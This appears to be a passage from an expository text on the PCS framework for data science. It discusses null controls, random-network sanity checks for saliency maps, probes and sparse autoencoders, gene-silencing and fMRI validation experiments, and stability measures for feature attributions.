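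A list of genes can also be stable without reflecting a real relationship. Among 5,000 genes that have nothing to do with an outcome, the most strongly correlated one typically has a correlation of about 0.35 with it in a sample of 120 patients. Bootstrapping does little to show that this correlation is a coincidence, because every bootstrap sample comes from the same patients. In both cases the researcher needs a control, meaning data or a model that lacks the structure she claims to have found. If her method finds the structure there too, she can't count the original result as evidence.

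### PCS hypothesis testing

Yu and Kumbier bring controls into PCS through their own form of hypothesis testing. The analyst begins with a null hypothesis, a simpler account under which her finding would be unremarkable. She turns it into a constrained perturbation: she generates data that have the features the null hypothesis allows but are otherwise random. Yu and Kumbier write these data as

$$D_0=\{x_0,y_0\}$$

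She then runs her whole analysis on $D_0$ and on the real data $D$, and compares the two perturbation intervals. If the intervals look alike, the simpler account is enough to explain her finding.

What a control can test depends on how the shuffle is constrained. In the earlier invented example, the biologist's three models selected gene A in 88–92% of runs. Shuffling her target gene's activity across all the samples would show her only what she already knew from the held-out error, because no model could predict the shuffled activity and none would pass her prediction screening. A more serious worry is that A and the target gene are related only because both are active in liver and quiet in muscle. To test this, she shuffles the target gene's activity only among samples of the same tissue, so models can still partly predict it from any gene that marks the tissue. If they now select A in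 10–25% of runs, tissue alone doesn't account for her finding, but if they select it in 80–90%, it probably does.

A traditional p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It usually comes from a single analysis and an assumed probability distribution. The PCS comparison also accounts for the analyst's choices in cleaning and modelling the data, and she can use any null data she can justify, including a simulation based on physical laws or a subset of the real data. However, the comparison has no fixed error rate, and Yu and Kumbier let the analyst judge how far apart the intervals must be.

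They consider hypothesis testing valid in principle but distrust p-values as small as $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-8}$, which researchers now commonly report. Such p-values depend on the far tail of the null distribution, where there are almost never enough data to check the distribution's shape. Ordinary simulation is little help, since an analyst would need about 100 million null data sets to see a one-in-100-million result even once. Also, if the study involved no randomisation, the null distribution may be so unrealistic that almost any real data would look extreme, in which case a tiny p-value mainly shows that the null was a poor description.

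One of Yu and Kumbier's two examples comes from neuroscience. Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham asked in 2017 whether patterns in the joint activity of many neurons are an expected by-product of simpler features, such as correlations over time. They generated artificial recordings that had the same simpler features as the real recordings but were otherwise as random as possible. A pattern that is just as strong in the artificial recordings can be explained by those features alone. Yu and Kumbier describe this work as a form of PCS inference, although it predates their paper.

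The other example, Yu and Kumbier's own study of gene regulation in fruit flies, uses real data as the control. The null hypothesis was that interactions between regulatory molecules appear equally often in different classes of genomic elements. They used inactive elements as a baseline and checked whether any interactions were unusually frequent by comparison. This baseline has the same measurement errors as the rest of the data, which are hard to reproduce in artificial data. However, inactive elements may differ from active ones in ways unrelated to the interactions.

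Yu's group has since applied the idea to AI agents that analyse data. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, gave OpenAI's Codex agent 11 public data sets, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked for an answer between 0 (a strong no) and 100 (a strong yes). For the null version, they shuffled every column of the data independently, which destroys all relationships. In both versions they also made changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst, such as replacing the column names with generic ones. They collected 100 answers per version and calculated the overlap between the two distributions:

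$$\text{OVL}=\int \min\big(f_{\text{real}}(x),f_{\text{null}}(x)\big)\,dx$$

An overlap of 0 means that the agent's answers on real and shuffled data are completely separate, and 1 means that they are indistinguishable.

On five data sets, the agent's average answer was yes and the overlap was below the cut-off of 0.2. On another five, the average answer was no. The remaining data set, about schools, had an average answer of 55.8, slightly more positive than the 53.5 for a data set about mortgages, but its overlap was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the mortgages. The control therefore makes the school result doubtful, but does not refute it, because the cut-off is arbitrary. On shuffled data, the agent sometimes reported a strong relationship because it misread a significance test or because it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

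### Networks with random weights

Researchers can also randomise the neural network itself. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, without citing PCS. In one, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether its saliency maps changed. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network can't have learned what distinguishes one kind of object from another, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

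Two methods passed: the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the output, and GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. It computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Those pictures closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

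For some other methods, the verdict depended on the stability measure. Integrated gradients, for example, is close to multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient:

$$E_i(x)=x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

where $S$ is the score for a class. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so $E_i$ is zero there whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit remains visible. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, the ranking of pixels stayed similar after randomisation. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Anyone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed this.

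Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the images could have caused the failures. If a picture contains only a digit, a map of the trained network should highlight the digit, but a map of a random network may do so too because there is nothing else to highlight. They therefore designed tasks for which the right maps would differ between the trained and random networks. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object that belonged to a particular group. With guided backpropagation, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both objects.

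This evidence is mainly example maps, but it refutes the idea that guided backpropagation always ignores the model. The method still isn't safe to use on ordinary photographs, where a user can't tell whether a map reflects anything the network learned. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that the test may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

### The dead-salmon argument

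In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with standard methods. They found statistically significant activity in its brain because they had tested thousands of voxels without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same kind of problem. They don't mention PCS, but their remedy closely resembles its hypothesis test.

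Méloux and colleagues collect reports of plausible findings in random networks for five kinds of method: saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, probes, circuit discovery and causal abstraction. Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. In circuit discovery, exhaustive searches of toy networks found several incompatible circuits even when the weights were random. Causal abstraction matches parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm, and Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing versions of it can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. Méloux and colleagues also criticise explanations based on human concepts and those that language models write about themselves, but there the evidence concerns instability and unfaithfulness, not random networks.

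Their own demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and a probe could then tell positive from negative reviews better than chance. Unlike the salmon, the network does carry information about sentiment in its activity, although it didn't learn it. Even a random network gives each word its own consistent pattern of activity, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "awful" goes with bad reviews.

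To correct for this, Méloux and colleagues apply the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised copies. They choose a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculate

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score for the trained network and $T_b$ is the score for copy $b$. In other words, $\hat p$ is roughly the share of random copies that do at least as well as the trained network.

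They tried the test on three findings, with 20 random copies each time:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies, and by less than the comparison with guessing had suggested.
- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here the copies kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors with which the network represents each word at the start. These already contained a good deal of geography, but the last layers of the trained network still did significantly better than the copies.

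The test therefore removes some findings and keeps others, as a useful control should. But with only 20 copies, the lowest possible $\hat p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, so one copy that does as well as the trained network by chance is enough to make a finding non-significant. The negative result for sentiment is therefore weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about it, especially as the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. Judging by the salmon example, a researcher should also correct for testing 12 layers, which would require at least 239 copies.

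Méloux and colleagues themselves call the test "a very low bar". They think the deeper problem is that many questions about networks have no unique answer. If a network has two parallel pathways and either is enough to produce a behaviour, a circuit containing only one of them fits the evidence as well as a circuit containing only the other. More data won't settle which is right. They propose that researchers specify three things in advance: the questions an explanation must answer, the forms it may take and a measure of error. The best explanation $e$ is then the one with the lowest expected error,

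$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(q(\mathcal{C}),S_e(q))\big]$$

where $q(\mathcal{C})$ is the network's true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives, and $D$ is the error. If several explanations tie, researchers should report all of them as uncertainty. This is a sensible discipline, but the experiments tested only the comparison with random copies, and only for probes.

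### Controls for sparse autoencoders and probes

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known random-network result for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took the idea from Adebayo and colleagues, and trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model wrote a label for each feature, and they scored each label by how well it predicted where the feature would be active. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random models, particularly for the larger models.

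Heap and colleagues also calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens (words or pieces of words), and this measure did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in random models most features responded to one or a few tokens in every layer. A label such as "the word *bank*" can be accurate in either kind of model, so a high score for labels doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

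Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature its direction. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values. In a milder version, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This "soft-frozen" SAE nearly matched an ordinary one on label accuracy (0.87 against 0.90) and on finding concepts with a probe (0.69 against 0.72), and did as well at editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

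Those numbers are less damaging than they look, because a cosine of 0.8 still allows a lot of learning. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can move until its cosine with that feature is 0.6, whereas two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With a fully frozen decoder, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, against about 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. Explained variance, a measure of how well an SAE reproduces the activity, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for one design. On probing, however, the fully frozen decoder equalled the ordinary SAE at one setting, with a score of 0.70. The result is a strong argument against relying on the probing score and a weaker one against relying on the others. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

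Controls can also support a finding. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) searched for the feature whose average activity differed most between two conditions, and found a difference of 31.55. It then shuffled the data 200 times and repeated the search each time. The largest difference averaged 1.43 across the shuffles, and none came close to 31.55. Repeating the search in every shuffle accounts for the selection of the best of many features, a correction missing from the salmon study. The control doesn't test whether the feature's label is right.

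### Choosing a control

A control tests only the properties in which it differs from the real model or data. The researcher should therefore write down what she claims training or the data contributed, and remove only that. The table lists some possible controls for the claim that a language model has learned where places are.

| Control | What it shares with the trained model | What a clear win over it supports |
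|---|---|---|
| Guess the average location | Nothing | The model's activity contains information about location |
| Randomise all the weights | Architecture and division of text into tokens | Training added some of that information |
| Randomise everything except the word embeddings | The above, plus the trained embeddings | Later layers added something to the embeddings |
| Train the same architecture on computer code | Architecture and training procedure | The kind of text used for training matters |

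*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which studies how well small language models predict recordings of human brain activity, relies on a comparison like the last one. Comparing trained models with random-weight models shows whether training helps at all. The main comparison is between models trained on children's stories and models trained on code, because only that one isolates the content of the training text.

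If a control is too weak, almost any finding will beat it. Heap and colleagues included one such control, a trained model that received fresh random noise in place of each word. Labels for its features scored close to chance, so a researcher who had used only this control would have concluded that the labels reflected what the trained models had learned. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports a similar difference between two controls. The researchers looked for a direction in a model's activity that carried information about a particular cue. They compared it with a random direction that had realistic statistics, and with a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels. The second control was stricter, because a fitting procedure may find a direction that affects the output even when the labels are meaningless.

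A control can also be easy to beat because it has a defect unrelated to what is being tested. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) gives an example from networks whose connections copy the wiring of a real brain. To test whether the wiring matters, researchers compare it with random wiring, but they also have to decide where to put the strong connections. One popular rule concentrates them between the most connected units, which weakens the signal in the rescaled network and lowers its performance. The real wiring then looks special because of where the strong connections were placed in the control. Researchers can fix this by applying the same rule to the real wiring before comparing the two.

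A control that is too strong keeps some of the structure in question, so a real finding looks like an artefact. This is probably true of the soft-frozen SAE and of the single-digit images, where the right answer is the same for the trained and the random network. A strict control is still reasonable if the claim is equally demanding. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues repeated their test with null data in which the variables explained 1% of the outcome instead of none of it. Two data sets that had passed, on mortgages and on red cards in football, now failed because the agent tended to answer yes even with such a weak effect. The stricter null is right for a school that wants to know whether smaller classes are worth the cost, since it needs an effect of a useful size, but not for a scientist who only wants to know whether any effect exists.

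A researcher who is unsure how strict to be can report the result against several controls. She should also test her method on data with a structure she has planted. Korznikov and colleagues did this with artificial activity built from 3,200 known features of varying frequency. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features. If a method misses that many, its failure to find a feature is hardly evidence that the network lacks it.

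## Confirming explanations by experiment in biology and neuroscience

Suppose the biologist's controls have ruled out tissue type as the reason gene A's activity rises and falls with that of her target gene. She still doesn't know whether A regulates the target, because both genes may respond to a third one she never measured. To find out, she has to change A's activity and see whether the target's activity changes too.

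Yu and Kumbier leave such questions to experiments. If gene A regulates the target, it should help to predict the target's activity under many experimental conditions, but a gene can predict that activity without regulating the target. Yu and Kumbier therefore describe PCS as a recommendation system, in which the analyst ranks candidates by how well and how stably they predict, and the laboratory tests the highest-ranked ones first. They hope that experiments chosen this way will succeed more often than others.

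An experimenter can check whether that hope is justified. Suppose 5% of the candidate genes regulate the target and the biologist can test twenty a year. Twenty genes picked at random would include about one regulator, so if she finds six in her top twenty, the ranking has saved her years of work. But in practice she doesn't know what fraction of the candidates are regulators, and she can estimate it only by also testing some genes that she ranked low. If six out of twenty low-ranked genes also turned out to be regulators, the ranking would have done no better than picking genes at random.

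### Checking candidates against existing research

The easiest way to test an explanation is to check it against what other laboratories have already found. Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017) did this in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, for a method that searches for variables that matter in combination. They studied the same 7,809 segments of the fruit fly genome that Yu and Kumbier later used in their simulations. About 10% of these are active enhancers, which switch genes on, in the early embryo. For each segment, the data include how strongly 23 transcription factors (proteins that bind to DNA and regulate genes) bind there, and the levels of 13 chemical marks on the proteins that package the DNA. These 36 variables can form 630 pairs and about 30 million groups of eight, so an analyst can't easily try every group.

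Iterative random forests (iRF) avoid the exhaustive search in three steps:

1. The analyst fits a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree divides the segments by one variable at a time, and at each split it chooses from a small random set of variables. She scores the variables by how much they helped to separate enhancers from other segments, then fits a new forest in which high-scoring variables enter the random sets more often. For the fly data, Basu and colleagues fitted five forests in a row.
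2. She follows each segment down each tree of the last forest and lists the variables on its path. She then draws several enhancer paths at random and keeps only the variables that all of them share. She repeats this many times.
3. She refits the last forest on a number of bootstrap samples (30 for the fly data) and repeats the second step on each.

A combination's stability score is the fraction of bootstrap samples in which it is selected. The second step works because common combinations are much more likely than rare ones to remain after repeated intersection. A combination that lies on 80% of the paths will be on all of five random paths about one time in three. For a combination on 20% of the paths, this happens about once in 3,000 tries. In a second data set, on how human cells splice RNA, Basu and colleagues found a combination of six variables among more than 100 billion possible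 combinations, using an amount of computation similar to that needed to fit ordinary random forests.

Refitting the forest hardly changed its predictive accuracy on the fly data. The area under the precision-recall curve stayed at about 0.5 from the first forest to the fifth, compared with about 0.1 for guessing. But the interpretation changed a great deal, from no three-variable combinations with a stability score above 0.5 in the first forest to nine in the fifth. In simulations where Basu and colleagues knew the true rule, the later forests recovered rules with up to eight variables, while a single ordinary forest rarely recovered more than two of them together. These simulations are a good reason to prefer the later forests, but the stability scores may be somewhat too high. The analyst calculates the variables' weights once, from the full training data, and uses them for every bootstrap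 sample, so the scores leave out any instability in the weights.

Twenty pairs of transcription factors had a stability score above 0.5, and Basu and colleagues found support in earlier publications for 16 of them (80%). Yu and Kumbier cite this figure as a reason to hope that stable results make good candidates for experiments. However, Basu and colleagues searched the literature for this support rather than running new experiments. They counted a pair as supported if one factor regulates the other, or if earlier researchers had linked joint binding by the two factors to higher activity of other genes. Evidence that one factor regulates the other doesn't show that the two act together on an enhancer.

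The figure also lacks a baseline. All twenty pairs come from eight factors, which can form only 28 pairs, and several of the eight are among the best-studied proteins in the fly embryo. Basu and colleagues don't report how many of the other eight pairs have similar support. If most of them do, the 80% reflects how thoroughly biologists have studied these proteins more than how well iRF works. Among the twenty, the supported pairs had an average score of 0.90, only slightly higher than the 0.87 for the unsupported ones. The pair of Giant and Medea scored 0.97 and had no support, but the lack of support doesn't refute the interaction, since nobody may have looked for it.

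Too little has been published on combinations of three factors to check them against the literature, so Basu and colleagues instead examined held-out segments for one such combination (Krüppel, Giant and Zelda). Where Krüppel binding was below its median, fewer than 10% of segments were active, whatever the levels of the other two. Where all three bound strongly, as many as 60% were active. The pattern therefore holds in data not used to fit the model, but it is still an association. Basu and colleagues present such combinations as candidates for follow-up experiments and warn that the proteins may not physically interact.

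In medicine, analysts can sometimes use an experiment that someone has already run. In *Stable discovery of interpretable subgroups via calibration in causal studies*, Dwivedi, Tan and colleagues (2020) applied PCS to a randomised trial that compared the painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in 8,076 patients. On average, Vioxx caused fewer gastrointestinal problems but more cardiovascular problems involving blood clots. The researchers wanted to find groups of patients for whom these effects were unusually large. Nobody can check a predicted effect for a single patient, because each patient took only one of the drugs.

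Dwivedi and colleagues fitted 18 methods for estimating how the drug's effect varies between patients. All of them did poorly overall, but the patients predicted to have the largest effects did have larger effects as a group, including in data left out of the fitting. They ranked the methods by how well this result held up under seven perturbations of the data, averaged the best ones, and simplified the combined estimate into three groups of patients for each type of side effect. They examined the same groups in a separate randomised trial of 2,587 patients and found further support for them. Because the trials assigned the drug at random, they give strong evidence that it caused the difference in outcomes within a group. They don't show that the traits defining the group made the drug more harmful, because the trials didn't assign those traits.

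### Silencing pairs of genes in heart cells

A study of cardiac hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, followed its analysis with a new laboratory experiment. Qianru Wang led the work in Euan Ashley's laboratory at Stanford, and Yu was one of the corresponding authors. It appeared in *Nature Cardiovascular Research* in 2025, and Kay (2026) describes it in *Behind the Science*. The team was looking for epistasis, in which the effect of one gene depends on another. Genome-wide association studies, the usual way to search for disease genes, test genetic variants one at a time and so can miss these interactions.

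The team used nearly 30,000 magnetic resonance images of hearts from UK Biobank, a large British health database, and genetic analyses of more than 300 human hearts. They first reduced 15 million genetic variants to about 1,400, then used a machine learning model to rank possible interactions among them. Rewolinski and Yu list the study among the successes of PCS and describe the method as one for data with a weak signal. Of the three genes that stood out, researchers already knew that TTN is involved in heart muscle disease and that IGF1R helps regulate the heart's development and metabolism, but they knew much less about CCDC141.

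Ashley told Kay that to establish causality the team had to "go into cells and actually manipulate those genes". They grew heart muscle cells in the laboratory and used short pieces of RNA to silence the genes in pairs. They pumped hundreds of thousands of cells in single file through narrow channels, past a high-speed camera that recorded each cell's size and shape. Enlarged cells are a hallmark of the disease. Silencing any two of the three genes significantly reduced the enlargement.

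This is much stronger evidence than a stable ranking, because the team changed the genes and the cells changed. However, a test for interaction must also compare the pair with each gene alone. If $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the reductions in cell size from silencing each gene separately, and $\Delta_{AB}$ is the reduction from silencing both, one simple measure is

$$I=\Delta_{AB}-(\Delta_A+\Delta_B)$$

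Suppose silencing one gene shrinks the cells by 4% and silencing the other shrinks them by 3%. If silencing both shrinks them by 7%, the genes may be acting separately. If it shrinks them by 15%, the genes have a joint effect of 8 percentage points beyond the sum of their separate effects. Kay reports that changes to a single gene had little effect compared with changes to several, which suggests an interaction, but she gives no effect sizes.

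The experiment also differs from the original finding in what it changed and what it measured. The model ranked inherited variants, which may alter a gene's activity only slightly, whereas silencing can reduce it much more. The images showed whole hearts, while the experiment measured single cells. Rewolinski and Yu call the genes "experimentally validated" causal drivers of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the inherited form of the disease. The experiment supports a causal effect on the size of heart cells, but a claim about patients needs further evidence.

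Three successful pairs also cannot show how good the ranking was. They are combinations of the same three genes, so they are not independent tests, and all of them came from the top of the list. If the team had also silenced some low-ranked pairs and found little effect, readers would have more reason to trust the method's next set of candidates.

### Turning a model of the brain into a testable statement

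Neuroscientists usually can't switch off part of a healthy person's brain, but they can control what the person sees, hears or reads. They can therefore use a model that predicts brain activity to choose a stimulus, then test whether it has the predicted effect.

*The DeepTune framework for modeling and characterizing neurons in visual cortex* (Abbasi-Asl, Chen and colleagues, 2018) studies V4, an area in the middle of the primate visual system whose role scientists don't understand well. DeepTune generates images from deep networks that can predict how single V4 neurons respond to pictures. Yu and Kumbier treat these images as suggestions for further study. An experimenter could test each one by showing it to the animal while recording from the same neuron. Other groups, including Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo in 2019, have used synthetic images to drive neurons in the visual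 cortex. But an image that excites a neuron is not yet an explanation, because someone still has to work out which features of the image matter.

In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) produce an explanation in words and then test it. They present their method, generative causal testing (GCT), as an extension of PCS to experimental design. The researchers changed the text that people read and measured the response with fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

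They began with three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of spoken stories in a scanner. For every voxel, they fitted two regressions that predict the signal from a language model's internal activity as it processes the same words, one using OPT and the other using LLaMA. These are the same kind of encoding model as in Yu's earlier film study, which used visual filters instead of a language model. As a prediction screen, they kept only voxels whose predicted and actual signals had a correlation above 0.15 on held-out stories. From these they chose 500 varied voxels per person, with an average correlation of 0.35.

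A regression on thousands of language-model activations doesn't tell a reader what the voxel responds to. Antonello and colleagues therefore turned each one into a short phrase:

1. They gave the encoding model a large catalogue of phrases, each one to three words long, and took the 50 with the highest predicted responses.
2. They showed 30 of these, chosen at random, to GPT-4 and asked for a common theme. This gave five candidates, such as "food preparation".
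3. They had GPT-4 write new phrases on each theme, and kept the theme whose phrases gave the highest predicted response.

So far the procedure tests only whether the phrase describes the encoding model. To test whether it describes the brain, Antonello and colleagues chose 17 voxels per person and had GPT-4 write stories with one paragraph on the theme of each voxel. The same three people then read the stories in the scanner. For voxel $v$, the result is

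$$d_v=r_{v,v}-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq v} r_{v,j}$$

where $r_{v,j}$ is the voxel's average response to the paragraph written for voxel $j$, and $n$ is the number of paragraphs. The paragraphs for the other voxels therefore serve as controls. A voxel that responds equally to any text scores zero.

Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraph than to the others. About half would have done so if the explanations had been worthless. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations of the voxel's signal, and it was statistically significant for each person separately. Antonello and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable increase for most voxels was between 0.4 and 0.7. The results varied widely even within one person. In the second subject, who read six stories while the others read two each, the increase was 0.79 for the "measurements" voxel and 0.60 for the "food preparation"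 voxel, but the "surprise" and "hair and clothing" voxels responded less to their own paragraphs than to the others.

These results support the causal claim that, for many of these voxels, reading about the voxel's theme raises its signal. They don't show that a person needs the voxel to understand the theme, which would require interfering with the brain itself. They also don't show that the theme is the only one that raises the signal, or that it is the best description of what the voxel responds to. Voxels often responded to paragraphs on related themes too. For example, "directions" and "locations" raised the signal in some of the same voxels. Another voxel's explanation was "birthdays", and its signal rose when people read about them, but Antonello and colleagues doubt that any part of the brain is devoted to birthdays and suggest that the voxel may respond to social gatherings. Deciding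 between these explanations would require a story about a gathering that isn't a birthday.

Many voxels also respond to more than one theme. When Antonello and colleagues replaced the full encoding model with the answer to a single yes-or-no question about the text, predictive accuracy fell by about half on average. They also tried to drive some voxels using two different explanations for each, and usually only one worked.

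### Testing whole brain regions

To check the method against established knowledge, Antonello and colleagues applied it to eight regions that neuroscientists had already studied. All eight responded to their paragraphs in the second subject, and some of the explanations matched earlier findings, such as "body parts" for a region known to respond to bodies. These results don't prove that the method's explanations of unfamiliar regions are right, but failure here would have left little reason to trust them.

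Three of the regions are known to respond to places, and each responded to the paragraphs written for the other two. Antonello and colleagues therefore searched for themes that would drive one region and not the others. In the second subject, they succeeded with "location names" for the retrosplenial cortex and "unappetizing foods" for the parahippocampal place area, but the new theme for the occipital place area drove all three regions. In the third subject, the search succeeded for all three. "Unappetizing foods" is a strange theme for a place region. The experiment confirmed that it separates the parahippocampal place area from the other two regions, but a theme chosen for that purpose needn't describe the region's main function.

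They also searched for stories that would drive one of five language regions while suppressing the others, and found none. They take this as strong support for the five regions doing the same thing. That inference depends on how likely the search was to find a difference if one existed, and the search can fail in one person and succeed in another, as it did for the occipital place area. Their comparison with other parts of the brain is more direct evidence. The language regions' responses to the various themes were on average more alike than those of 94% of random pairs of similar-sized regions in one subject and 99% in the other.

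### How well stability predicted success

Antonello and colleagues investigated why some voxels hadn't responded. GPT-4 had written paragraphs that fitted the themes, and how closely a paragraph fitted had almost no relationship with whether the voxel responded. Most of the encoding models also predicted high responses to the paragraphs. The researchers concluded that the encoding models must often be wrong about the brain, even though all of them had passed the prediction screen.

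They found a better guide in a stability score. For each voxel, they took the two encoding models, one built on OPT and one on LLaMA, and calculated the correlation between their predictions for all the different phrases in the stories:

$$s_v=\text{corr}_g\big(f_v^{\text{OPT}}(g),\,f_v^{\text{LLaMA}}(g)\big)$$

where $g$ runs over the phrases. A score near 1 means that the choice of language model makes little difference to what the voxel seems to prefer. In all three people, voxels with higher scores tended to respond more strongly to their own paragraphs.

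This is the most direct evidence in these studies that stability helps pick explanations that experiments confirm. It is more impressive because Antonello and colleagues had already chosen each person's 17 voxels from the 40 with the highest stability scores out of 500, and a relationship is usually harder to detect within such a narrow range. Because of this selection, the success rate of 41 out of 51 applies only to very stable explanations of voxels that the models predict well. The other 1,449 explanations might have been confirmed much less often.

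The score also covers only one kind of perturbation. Both encoding models learned from the same scans of the same stories, so they can make the same mistake. If food and family often occurred together in those stories, both models could link a voxel to food when it actually responds to family.

A larger test gave much less consistent results. Antonello and colleagues divided the prefrontal cortex into small circular regions and generated an explanation for each. They kept only regions with a stability score of at least 0.6 and grouped the remaining explanations into four themes (recognition, dialogue, time and measurements). They then wrote stories to test them, though the first subject couldn't take part.

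| | Second subject | Third subject |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate regions | 582 | 535 |
| Passed the stability cut-off | 73 | 128 |
| Responded significantly | 47 (64%) | 21 (16%) |
| Excluded by the cut-off | 509 | 407 |

The third subject had more stable candidates than the second but far fewer successes. The encoding models predicted slightly better across the whole brain for the third subject, so less accurate models don't seem to be the reason. The two subjects also moved their heads about equally little while reading the stories. Some of the 107 regions that didn't respond significantly may have had correct explanations with effects too small to detect. Even so, an analyst with only the prediction and stability scores would have expected the third subject's explanations to do at least as well as the second's.

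The counts also overstate how much independent evidence there is. The regions contained an average of 1,019 voxels, each a cube with sides of 2.6 millimetres. Without overlap, 582 such regions would fill about ten litres, several times the volume of a human brain. Many of them must therefore share most of their voxels, and the 47 successes may represent only a few separate areas. The agreement between the two people is more persuasive, because regions that responded to each of the four themes appeared in similar places in both brains, and overlap within one brain can't explain that.

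The test can't show whether the cut-off of 0.6 was useful, because Antonello and colleagues didn't test the regions it excluded. A success rate of 16% means that the cut-off helped a great deal if only 2% of the excluded regions would have responded in the third subject, but not if 16% would have. The researchers could have found out by including a random sample of 50 excluded regions in the same scanning sessions, since fMRI records the whole brain at once. They would have needed extra paragraphs only for themes the four categories didn't cover.

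## Checking attributions when the input changes

A trained network is much easier to experiment on than a brain. The researcher with the cats-and-dogs classifier can alter a picture slightly, run the network again in a fraction of a second and compare the two heat maps. If the network still classifies the picture as a cat with the same confidence, but the brightest area has moved from the ears to the tail, she should hesitate to report that the network relies on the ears. This is the simplest stability check on a neural network, because she doesn't have to retrain anything.

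### The local Lipschitz measure

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure for this check. They named it after Lipschitz continuity, a mathematical condition that limits how fast a function can change:

$$\hat L(x_i)=\max_{x_j\in B_\epsilon(x_i)}\frac{\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_j)\rVert_2}{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert_2}$$

$x_i$ is the input the researcher wants to explain, and $x_j$ is an altered version of it. The function $f$ is the attribution method, not the network, so $f(x_i)$ is the list of scores for $x_i$. The set $B_\epsilon(x_i)$ contains every input within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x_i$, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set $\epsilon$ to 0.1. The double bars denote Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Each ratio divides the distance the scores move by the distance the input moves, and $\hat L(x_i)$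 is the largest ratio for any $x_j$ in $B_\epsilon(x_i)$.

Suppose a method gives the ears, the tail and the background scores of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A researcher changes the input by 0.1, and the scores become (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The scores have changed by $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2+0^2}$, or about 0.71, so the ratio of the change in the scores to the change in the input is about 7.1. If the scores had changed only to (0.65, 0.25, 0.1), the ratio would have been about 0.71.

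No value of $\hat L$ is good or bad in itself, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it only to compare methods. Even these comparisons require care, because multiplying all of a method's scores by ten also multiplies $\hat L$ by ten. The formula doesn't require the prediction to stay the same, so the researcher has to check that separately. She also can't try every $x_j$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 tries per input, or 40 for slow methods, so the true maximum may be higher than their estimates. For categorical data, where a change of 0.1 means nothing, they compared each case with nearby real cases.

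Some researchers use "stability" in another sense. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) measures how often the network's prediction stays the same after small changes to the set of inputs that an attribution selects. A high score doesn't mean that the attribution itself would stay the same.

### Small changes that rewrite a saliency map

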